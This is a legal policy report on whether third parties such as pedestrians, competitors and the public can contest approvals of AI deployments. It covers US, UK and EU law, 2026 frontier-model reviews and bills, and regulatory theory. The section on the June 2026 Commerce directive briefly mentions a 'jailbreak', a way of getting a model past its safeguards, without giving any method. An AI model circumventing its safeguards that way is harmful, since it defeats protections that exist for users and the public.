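# Giving Affected Third Parties Standing to Challenge AI Deployment Approvals

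## Approvals, affected people and the right to challenge

When a public body approves a company's use of an AI system, some of the consequences fall on people who neither built nor approved it. Courts and countries differ on whether and how these people may contest the approval. On 10 August 2023, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) allowed Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, to charge fares for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies had objected that driverless cars were blocking traffic and that the public could see the companies' operating data only in redacted form. The commission's staff ruled that this was not a proper protest because it reopened matters the commission had already decided and rested on policy objections.

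The resolution was a deployment approval, meaning a decision by a public body, or a body it authorises, that allows an AI system to go into use or stay in use. The applicant is the company seeking approval, here Waymo, and the regulator is the body that decides. An affected third party is any other person or group affected by the deployment.

AI deployments can affect third parties in very different ways. Some people are physically at risk, such as pedestrians, or a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped car. Others are judged by a system. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) calls these people "decision subjects" and gives the example of Houston, where the school district rated teachers with a statistical method for predicting academic growth and ended some contracts as a result. Twelve teachers and their union won in court because the vendor kept its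 method secret and the teachers could not meaningfully challenge their scores. Workers may lose their income. Transport Topics' *San Francisco Approves Waymo, Cruise Operation 24/7* described two driverless fleets about to compete with taxi and ride-hailing services that depend on human drivers. Competitors may lose sales to a rival whose product the regulator approved too easily. The public may also bear a risk that cannot be tied to any one person, such as the chance that a widely used model helps someone carry out an attack. Competitors can fairly easily bring a claim over lost sales before an American judge, but it is very hard for a citizen to bring one over a small share of a common risk.

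### Standing in the US federal courts

Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a particular challenge before a court or tribunal. Judges settle it before they ask whether the approval was lawful, so a challenger with a good argument can still lose at the door. The federal courts derive their test from Article III of the US Constitution, which confines them to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) restates it in three parts:

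- **Injury.** The challenger has suffered, or likely will suffer, a harm that is concrete, personal to them, and actual or imminent.
- **Causation.** The defendant's conduct likely caused the harm or will cause it.
- **Redress.** The order the challenger wants from the court would likely relieve the harm.

A company can easily establish standing to challenge a rule that binds it. An outsider who objects to how the government treats somebody else usually struggles to do so, as the Supreme Court's 2024 mifepristone case shows. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, for relaxing its conditions on the abortion drug. The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor took mifepristone, but they argued that looser conditions would send them more patients with complications, taking up their time and exposing them to liability.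 All nine justices found this too speculative. The Court held that an outsider must show a predictable chain of events from the government's action to the outsider's own injury. It said that competitors, suppliers and customers of a regulated firm, visitors to a regulated forest, and owners of neighboring property often can. It also rejected the argument that these plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise nobody would, reasoning that some questions belong to the political process.

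Applied to AI, that list favours a rival developer or taxi firm over a pedestrian. But it binds only federal courts, and state courts, including the one that heard San Francisco's case against the Waymo approval, apply their own rules.

### Small risks spread over many people

Several of the harms people fear from AI are unlikely to happen to any one person, but many people are exposed to them. The federal standing test handles such harms badly, and the clearest example involves car tyres.

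In 2005 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, required new cars to warn drivers of under-inflated tyres. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, arguing that Congress had ordered a stricter rule, which would prevent injuries to several hundred Americans a year. The carmakers' association, which had joined the lawsuit, disputed the group's right to sue, though the regulator did not. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court that reviews many agency decisions, accepted that a car crash is a concrete and personal injury however many people have one. But the injury also had to be imminent. Several hundred people out of 300 million comes to a yearly risk of one or two in a million for each person, and nobody could say who would be injured or when. Combining the claims of the group's 130,000 members did not help, because each claim was still remote.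 The court also declined to treat the added risk itself as an injury, reasoning that everyone in the population bears the same risk, so it is particular to no one.

Earlier decisions of the same court nevertheless required it to allow an exception. A challenger may rely on risk if it shows that the agency's decision substantially increases the danger to its members and that the total danger they then face is itself substantial. The judges added that they would read "substantial" very strictly.

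It is hard to tell from the numbers how strict the test is. A year earlier, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit had let an environmental group contest exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The industry put the added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000 per person, and the regulator put it at 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four of them to fall ill, and that was enough for standing. Public Citizen then estimated a larger risk of a worse outcome. It put the added lifetime risk of death from the tyre rule at roughly 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000, or about two to eleven deaths among its 130,000 members.

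Public Citizen lost anyway. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit found the estimate unreliable for two reasons. The group's statistician had included recalled tyres, whose failures mostly came from structural defects, and had left out the 39 percent of cars in which the alternative standard would have triggered the warning later. The claim failed because of the quality of its evidence, not because of the size of the risk. Good evidence would be harder to get for someone contesting an AI approval, because a new model has no equivalent of tyre accident records and its developer holds most of the test results.

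The Supreme Court has since narrowed the gap. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a dispute about sales of fire-damaged timber, four dissenting justices would have accepted a realistic likelihood that some of an organisation's members would be harmed as enough for standing. According to the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*, Justice Scalia replied for the majority that a test of statistical probability "would make a mockery of our prior cases".

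The 2007 tyre opinion points people in this position to lawsuits against the manufacturer after an accident, and to Congress, which can create new rights to sue companies or use its oversight and budget powers on the regulator. Lawsuits for damages come only after someone is hurt, which is a serious limitation when the harm is rare but very large.

### The British test

The rule in England and Wales is looser. Section 31(3) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires a "sufficient interest" in the matter but does not define it. *Standing* (Campbell and Parekh, 2025), a barristers' briefing on the case law, quotes Lord Reed's view that sufficiency depends on context, particularly on what best serves the purposes of judicial review. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful and adequately reasoned, but does not retake the decision.

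In *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of a proposed cluster of wind turbines that would block an osprey's route to its fishing loch without harming anyone's property. The court thought it would be contrary to the purpose of environmental law if no individual could object, since the osprey cannot. The objector must have a genuine interest in the subject and know enough about it to act for the public; a "busybody" does not qualify. A US federal court, by contrast, would start by looking for a person whom the turbines injure.

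English judges have sometimes been less generous. In a run of cases brought by the Good Law Project, a campaigning organisation, they weighed the gravity of the alleged breach, the claimant's own position and whether someone else was better placed to sue. More recent rulings have been less strict. In 2024 Mrs Justice Lieven accepted a community planning group as claimant, although its opponents argued that the local planning authority was the obvious claimant, and she declined to read the Good Law Project decision as setting a new test. Under this approach a digital-rights group with real expertise could plausibly challenge an AI approval on the public's behalf, whereas in a US federal court it would need at least one member with an injury of their own.

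### Four points at which an outsider can act

The earliest opportunity to object is to comment before the decision, and a lawsuit normally comes last. In California, any person, group or organisation may protest or respond to an application like Waymo's within 20 days. The California Public Utilities Commission extended this to seven weeks, partly at San Francisco's request, and received one protest, two responses expressing concern and 38 in support. In May 2023 San Francisco (2023) commented again, on the draft approval. Commenting costs little and requires no standing, but it gives the commenter few rights over what happens next.

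An intervenor is an outsider whom the regulator admits as a party to its proceeding, typically with the right to submit evidence, contest the applicant's evidence and appeal. US nuclear licensing works this way. The regulator usually asks for precise objections and proof of a personal stake, and the intervenor needs lawyers and experts to use these rights.

After a decision, challengers can file an administrative appeal, asking the regulator or a tribunal above it to reconsider. San Francisco applied to the commission for a rehearing of the Waymo approval. In the mifepristone dispute, opponents of the drug petitioned the FDA unsuccessfully in 2002 and 2019 before suing in 2022. Australia has more stages of review, which Lyons and colleagues propose as a model for contesting algorithmic decisions. The agency reviews its own decision, an external tribunal can then review it afresh, and a court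 can examine its legality. Someone with standing can also demand a written statement of the facts, evidence and reasons behind the decision.

The remaining route is the courts, where challenges to US federal agencies mostly run under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that such a challenge must wait for a final decision, so no one can challenge a draft, and that the judge works from the agency's own record. Objections that nobody raised in time are therefore hard to raise later. San Francisco's suit against the California Public Utilities Commission failed in 2025 partly because no one had challenged the commission's earlier policy decision on driverless cars, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

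### Procedure, merits and remedies

A challenge to procedure alleges that the regulator skipped a required step, such as studying an effect, consulting someone or explaining its decision. A challenge to the merits alleges that the regulator reached the wrong answer, for instance by approving a system that is not safe enough. In Australia, a body that reviews the merits can consider facts, law and policy and make a new decision. A court conducting judicial review can only examine whether the decision was lawful and order the original decision-maker to decide again.

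US courts are close to the procedural end. They overturn an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. They do not overturn a decision merely because they would have decided differently. An outsider who believes an AI system is dangerous must therefore usually argue that the regulator overlooked the danger. Even if the regulator skipped a required step, Kennedy (2009) stressed in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* that losing a procedural right gives no standing unless the loss affects some concrete interest.

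The remedies a challenger can seek include a stay, which suspends the approval while the challenge is pending. San Francisco asked the commission for a stay of the Waymo approval, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) records the city's claim that it would otherwise suffer serious harm. Cases are slow, and without a stay an approved system can operate throughout the dispute, which in San Francisco's case lasted into 2025.

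A remand sends the decision back to the regulator to redo, while vacatur cancels the approval. Federal judges treat vacatur as the ordinary remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they may remand and leave the approval in force meanwhile. A December 2025 ruling cancelled the approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone because the record lacked the required analyses (National Law Review, *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses*, 2026). In *Healthy Gulf v. Haaland*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia chose remand without vacatur even though it found that the government had not properly studied the effects of a sale.

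Whether vacatur is available at all is now in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) describes the federal government's argument that a court may set a decision aside only for the parties before it, which would depart from decades of practice. If courts accepted that argument, a pedestrian who won a challenge to an AI approval would gain nothing for other pedestrians, and it is not obvious how a regulator could withdraw its approval of a general-purpose model for one plaintiff only.

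### Why the evidence comes mostly from environmental permits

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, including when they permit a private project. Historically, some 95 percent or more of the actions it covers have fallen into categories that normally cause no significant effect and need no individual study. About 4 percent get a short environmental assessment. The remaining 1 percent or less, where an agency can reasonably foresee significant effects, require an environmental impact statement, a report of 150 to 300 pages that compares alternatives, takes in public comment and has a two-year deadline. NEPA does not stop an agency from approving a damaging project once it has properly studied the damage. It also contains no general right to sue, so outsiders sue under the Administrative Procedure Act,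 arguing that the study is missing or inadequate. After five decades of these lawsuits, under a statute that covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, there is a detailed record of studies, comments, judgments and government surveys of the litigation, and no system for approving AI has a comparable one.

The parallel with AI is closest where a system operates in a particular place. The federal standing test suits plaintiffs such as a pipeline's neighbours, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its main precedent on risk concerned environmental harm to people in a specific area. Driverless taxis fit this pattern fairly well, unlike a chatbot available everywhere. A developer can also alter or withdraw software after approval far more easily than a builder can alter or remove a dam.

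The law on outside challenges is also changing. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies (Congressional Research Service, *Deference Squared*, 2025). Only three lower courts had cancelled an agency action between then and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure, though it was not yet law at that point (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Most of the available evidence on outside challenges therefore dates from a period when judges examined these studies more closely than they do now.

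## Who can contest an AI approval under current law

The broadest right in US law to contest the approval of an AI product comes from a 1976 provision on medical devices in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. When the FDA approves a high-risk device, which may be AI software, any interested person can ask for a review of the approval. Laws and orders written specifically for AI give outsiders less opportunity to contest approvals. Many don't provide for an approval decision, or leave it to the system's maker. The US government made its 2026 decisions on the most powerful models in private.

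### The 2026 US reviews of frontier models

No US federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary framework that lets the government review these models before release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes a clause of the order that rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The think tank also reports that officials finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

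On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used a different power to direct the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it. The concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Five senators described the episode in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

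The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. It had told the government about the partners' participation. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

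A software firm that had built its product on Fable 5 would have known little except that the model had stopped working, and it would have had difficulty suing. Most US controls on sensitive exports rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the June directive rested on that statute, the firm could not have sued in the usual way. It could still have argued that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but both claims are hard to win, and the controls would probably have ended before a judge ruled.

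The senators asked what notice, chance to submit evidence and right of appeal the affected companies had. They separately asked how the administration would avoid disrupting customers' access, but did not ask what remedy customers had.

Someone who thought these models too dangerous to release was in a weaker position than the customer. That person would have wanted to contest the restoration on 30 June or the clearance of GPT-5.6, but a court challenge requires a final decision. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a decision is final only if it ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. On paper, the clearance of GPT-5.6 had no legal consequences, because OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for it.

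The Center for American Progress argues that after the June directive, developers in practice had to get the government's consent, since they had all seen what happened to Anthropic. If that is right, developers need an approval that outsiders cannot contest because it is officially voluntary. A developer could perhaps sue over the pressure, but it has a product to launch and good reason to settle. The center also warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which he or his family had invested. The first company could easily prove an injury, but it might have no formal decision to challenge.

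As a remedy, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model. That would help the software firm but do little for the person who objects to a release, because allowing a release is not a restriction.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal framework for advanced AI, on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would not require a licence to release a model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier, an independent organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's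 safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes an expedited hearing for the developer, followed by review in the federal courts in Washington, and mentions no such right for anyone else. The bill itself matches the summary on the hearing but is more open on court review.

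Only the developer can apply for a hearing, and it must do so within 10 days after the Secretary serves a provisional order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer also receives the information the Secretary relied on. Only the developer can apply to have an order rescinded, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

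The clause on court review, by contrast, covers "any civil action" seeking review of an emergency order and does not specify who may bring one. The Administrative Procedure Act's general rule, that a person adversely affected by a decision may sue, would then presumably apply. A customer cut off by an order has suffered a concrete loss and would have a fair claim to standing, but it would also have to show that the statute arguably protects its interest.

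Timing would limit the value of that claim. A provisional order can last 45 days, and courts may not review it until the Secretary issues a final order, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's powers are unconstitutional. The Anthropic episode lasted 18 days, so it would have fitted inside that period. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but would report provisional orders only to congressional committees.

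Some outsiders would be subject to the order's penalties but would not get the hearing. An emergency order binds anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer in the suspended activity, which could include a cloud provider or a reseller. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to 10 years in prison. A company sued for penalties could not argue in that suit that the final order was invalid.

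People who fear a model would have fewer legal options than people who depend on it. If the Secretary declined to issue an order, a challenge would face the obstacle of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. If the Secretary rescinded an order, they could read the published reasons, but they would get no hearing beforehand, and the bill does not settle whether they could sue afterwards.

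The definition of catastrophic risk is a further limit, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It would not cover a model that injured thousands of people one at a time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared an earlier federal draft with state laws, noted that the draft had no single-incident condition. The draft would therefore have covered more of the widely spread harms that the federal standing test also handles badly.

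Developers would have to publish each verifier's report within 30 days, with trade secrets, security details and certain other material redacted. The government's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If a redaction went too far, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review, but a journalist or campaign group could not.

The bill does create one cause of action for injured people, against the verifier. A person who suffers death or serious physical injury, or their representative, could sue for "willful misconduct" and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff could not demand documents until the court had resolved a motion to dismiss. A verifier that had met its obligations under the bill and the regulations would not be liable as a matter of law, and it would be immune from every other claim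 arising from a catastrophe. The federal and participating state attorneys general would be responsible for seeking penalties against developers.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals available by early December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (release carried by Targeted News Service, 3 December) would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Only summaries of these proposals were available, not the bill texts. None of the summaries mentions a right for outsiders to contest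 a decision, but a short summary could easily omit one.

The omission would matter most for MONITOR, because that bill would create the first true deployment approval for frontier models in US law. Even if the bill contains no clause on lawsuits, the ordinary rules of judicial review would apply unless Congress excluded them, as it did for export controls. Each approval would be a final decision with a record, and anyone with standing could ask a federal court to review it. Competitors would again find this easier than members of the public. Formal licensing could therefore allow court challenges to decisions that officials now make informally.

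The SAFE AI draft helps outsiders mainly after the fact, by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Before release, it relies on the evaluators and the Secretary of Commerce, who could block a model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised strong government oversight and "due process" without specifying for whom. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately.

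Other proposals focus on the government's own power to stop a model. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would add a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The proposals no longer agree on overriding state law, since none of the three from December would displace stronger state rules.

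### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require covered developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get the state's permission before releasing a model. An outsider therefore has no approval to contest and can only hope that the duties are enforced.

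California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns can bring their own lawsuits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private people no right to sue over violations. Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to these two laws, but whether private people can sue under it remains to be confirmed.

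### The European Union

The EU's AI Act takes its method from product-safety law. Before a company sells a high-risk system or puts it into use, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Independent certifiers designated by member states, called notified bodies, are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems. AI built into products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, generally goes through the product's existing procedure.

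A notified body's certificate is a deployment approval because a body authorised by the state issues it. A job applicant rejected by a system that its provider assessed itself has no such official decision to appeal. Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including certificates, but does not specify who may use it. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have opened the procedure to parties with a legitimate interest.

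The applicant can still use Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Complainants don't need to show an injury or hire a lawyer, so this route is far more accessible than a US federal court. The authority can demand documents, require corrective action and order a system off the market.

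A complaint under the AI Act is still much weaker than an appeal. An appeal body has to rule on the case, whereas the market surveillance authority need only take the complaint into account in its work. The Act sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right to a reasoned decision, to see the provider's technical documentation, or to ask for the system to be suspended in the meantime. If the authority does nothing, national administrative law determines whether the complainant can go to court. By contrast, Article 78 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people sue a data protection authority that has not handled their complaint or reported progress within three months. Environmental groups can also ask EU institutions to review certain decisions, a right with no counterpart in the AI Act.

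Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as an employer) must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An explanation can supply evidence for a complaint or a discrimination claim, but it covers only one decision and does not address whether the system should be on the market.

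Articles 85 and 86 of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a complaint about a recruitment system can allege a breach of rules already in force, such as the ban on inferring emotions at work, but not a failure to meet the high-risk requirements. Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before then.

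Approved consumer organisations can also bring collective lawsuits against traders under the Act, because it is on the list of EU laws that can be enforced this way. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models but does not approve the models before release. Article 89 gives a specific right of complaint to companies that build their own products on such a model, but not to the public.

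### Approvals in particular sectors

AI systems also go through older approval schemes, which often give outsiders stronger rights. After the FDA grants premarket approval to a high-risk medical device, any interested person has 30 days to petition for a formal hearing or a review by an independent expert committee. This right matters more because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval bars most state-law damages claims over the device's safety, so a patient who cannot contest the approval may have no effective remedy later.

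Most AI devices go through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Anyone adversely affected by such a clearance can petition a federal appeals court, again within 30 days. The FDA generally keeps pending applications confidential and publishes clearances only after granting them, so the deadline may pass before most patients have encountered the device. A competing manufacturer that monitors the FDA's database is much better placed to petition in time.

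In US road vehicle regulation, third parties have a strong right of complaint, but it does not amount to a right of appeal. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so there is normally no approval to contest. A driverless vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel may need an exemption from the safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration must publish the application and invite comment before deciding, as it did before granting an exemption for Nuro's delivery robot in 2020. Any interested person can also petition the agency to investigate a defect. The agency must answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses, which is more than Article 85 guarantees. However, the D.C. Circuit held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) that courts cannot review such a refusal. State permits for robotaxis, such as California's, follow a separate procedure.

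The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026. Where a regime gives outsiders no way to challenge an approval, they may still be able to do so under general law.

| Regime | Who decides | What outsiders are told | Whether outsiders can appeal or sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary pre-release review | Federal officials, in talks with the developer | Framework unpublished; news comes from companies and the press | No procedure; probably no final decision to challenge |
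| US export-control order of 12 June 2026 | Department of Commerce | No public reasons at the time | Ordinary judicial review probably excluded; constitutional and excess-of-power claims remain |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (proposed) | Secretary of Commerce, for emergency orders | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, redacted | No hearing; court review of final orders names no plaintiff |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (proposed) | Department of Commerce | Not clear from summaries | Not clear from summaries |
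| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer; no state approval | Published safety frameworks | No private suit over violations, apart from California's retaliation claims |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer; no state approval | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | To be confirmed |
| EU high-risk systems | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | EU database, partly public; explanations under Article 86 | Complaint under Article 85; unclear access to appeals over certificates |
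| EU general-purpose models | Developer, supervised by the AI Office | Limited published information | Complaint for companies building on the model |
| US medical devices | FDA | Decisions published once made | Petition for review of an approval; court petition against a clearance, if adversely affected |
| US vehicle exemptions | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Application published for comment | Comment beforehand; court review, with standing |

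## The theoretical case for and against outside challenges

Under US law, a developer can contest an unfavourable decision about its AI system far more easily than anyone else can contest a favourable one. Legal scholars have debated whether to correct this kind of imbalance since the 1970s, mostly in relation to pollution, workplace safety and public works.

### Representing people the regulator overlooks

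In 1975 Richard Stewart, an American administrative lawyer, published an article on how judges' purpose in reviewing agency decisions had changed. Judges had once asked mainly whether an agency had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it over a private party. That test does little to constrain an agency when a statute tells it to act in the public interest and leaves it to choose between the people affected. The choice is then political, and critics believed that agencies habitually favoured the firms they dealt with every day. Judges responded by letting more people take part in agency proceedings and challenge decisions in court, and by requiring agencies to consider all the affected interests, which turned administrative law into what Stewart called "a surrogate political process".

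The Waymo approval fits this description because no statute specified how the California Public Utilities Commission should weigh cheaper rides against blocked ambulances or taxi drivers' incomes. On Stewart's account, an agency in that position most needs to hear policy objections like San Francisco's, which the commission's staff ruled out.

The theory assumes that somebody will speak for each interest and that a regulator required to listen will decide better. Stewart doubted both assumptions because nobody has a neutral way to decide which groups represent whom or how much weight each deserves, and because hearing them all takes time and money. Stewart (1983) went further in *The Limits of Administrative Law*, arguing that it was time to transfer much of the responsibility for enforcing administrative law from courts to other authorities, provided that new means of review replaced what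 the courts gave up. For AI, that would suggest an expert appeals tribunal open to outsiders.

### A third player against collusion

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives a more exact argument, first published in their 1991 article *Tripartism*. The argument starts from a pollution game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm either cleans up in good faith or evades the rules. The regulator either enforces flexibly, overlooking technical violations, or insists on every rule. The table gives the yearly result of each combination.

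| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm acts in good faith** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4m |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3m |

The firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons of pollution by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades and the regulator is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Good faith and flexibility would have removed more pollution for less money. If they meet repeatedly, each can start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. Cooperation can then last, because evasion this year brings strict enforcement next year.

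The same long relationship gives the firm a chance to win the regulator over by lobbying, friendship or bribery. Ayres and Braithwaite call this capture and model it as a change in what the regulator wants. A captured regulator gives some weight to the firm's costs as well as to the pollution removed. If it gives those costs enough weight, it stops punishing evasion, so the firm's bill falls from $2 million to $1 million and the public loses 50 tons of clean-up. A little sympathy for the firm can help, though, because it discourages the regulator from demanding an expensive filter after the firm has already cleaned up by other means.

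One proposed remedy for regulatory capture is to give a public interest group three powers: access to all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. If the regulator ignores a firm's evasion, the group can take the firm to court. The firm therefore has to capture both the regulator and the group, and its protection depends on its influence over whichever is less captured.

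Suppose, for illustration, that evasion saves the firm $1 million a year, and that capturing the regulator or any one group costs $300,000 a year. Evasion is profitable if the firm has to capture only the regulator, or the regulator and one group for $600,000. With three groups the total reaches $1.2 million, and the firm does better to comply. A single official representative of the public may therefore not be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite generally assume that one group takes part, but they want rival groups to be able to see the deals and compete for its place, so that a group that sells out risks losing its position. They also expect that some activists cannot be bought.

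But each new group can also sue a firm that has behaved well. In the game, the groups care about pollution and give no weight to the firm's costs, so they are tempted to do this, as the strict regulator is. More groups make capture harder, but they also make it more likely that one of them will wreck a good arrangement. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on a shared culture of reasonableness to prevent this, but that culture is not part of the game. A group that wants no driverless cars would have little reason to adopt it.

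Two of their conditions are hard to meet for AI. First, they propose the scheme for enforcing settled laws, but regulators are still working out what makes an AI system safe enough, so the parties may disagree about what counts as evasion. Second, they say the scheme fails where the weaker party lacks its own organisation and information. They would have the state pay for expert advisers, but to challenge an AI approval the group would also need the developer's test results. The verifiers in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act would have this information, but the developer would hire them and they could not sue.

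The third player can be a business instead of a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that flour millers might be best placed to police a cosy deal on wheat prices, and car rental firms to police the quality of cars. A hospital group buying diagnostic software, or a company building on a frontier model, could do the same for AI and would also find it easier to show standing than a charity would.

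### Harm that belongs to nobody in particular

Ayres and Braithwaite assume that some group cares enough to take part, but some AI harms may be too diffuse for any individual to have a case. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes harm to individuals, groups, and society. A biased facial recognition system wrongs the person it misidentifies and people of colour as a group. It also harms everyone, including people it never scans, because everyone has an interest in living in a country that treats citizens equally.

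Lawsuits by individuals protect that common interest poorly, for reasons Smuha sets out. People often don't know that a system has harmed them, and if they do, the harm may be too small to justify going to court. They may also have consented to the use of their data in exchange for a service, without thinking about how that use affects others.

She would borrow from European environmental law, which treats a clean environment as a public interest. Members of the public could obtain official information about an AI system without giving a reason, comment before a public body adopts one, and challenge the decision in court without proving that it harmed them. She would consider extending these rights to private systems that have become part of public life, such as social media platforms. She was responding to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which gave the public no such rights. The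 complaint and explanation rights in the final Act fall well short of her proposal.

The environmental model is narrower than Smuha's summary of it. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, the treaty behind these rights, countries may require someone who contests a project permit to show a sufficient interest or an impaired right. Environmental organisations that meet national criteria qualify automatically. The closest equivalent for AI would be a list of recognised organisations that could sue without needing an injured member, which is less radical than giving everyone standing.

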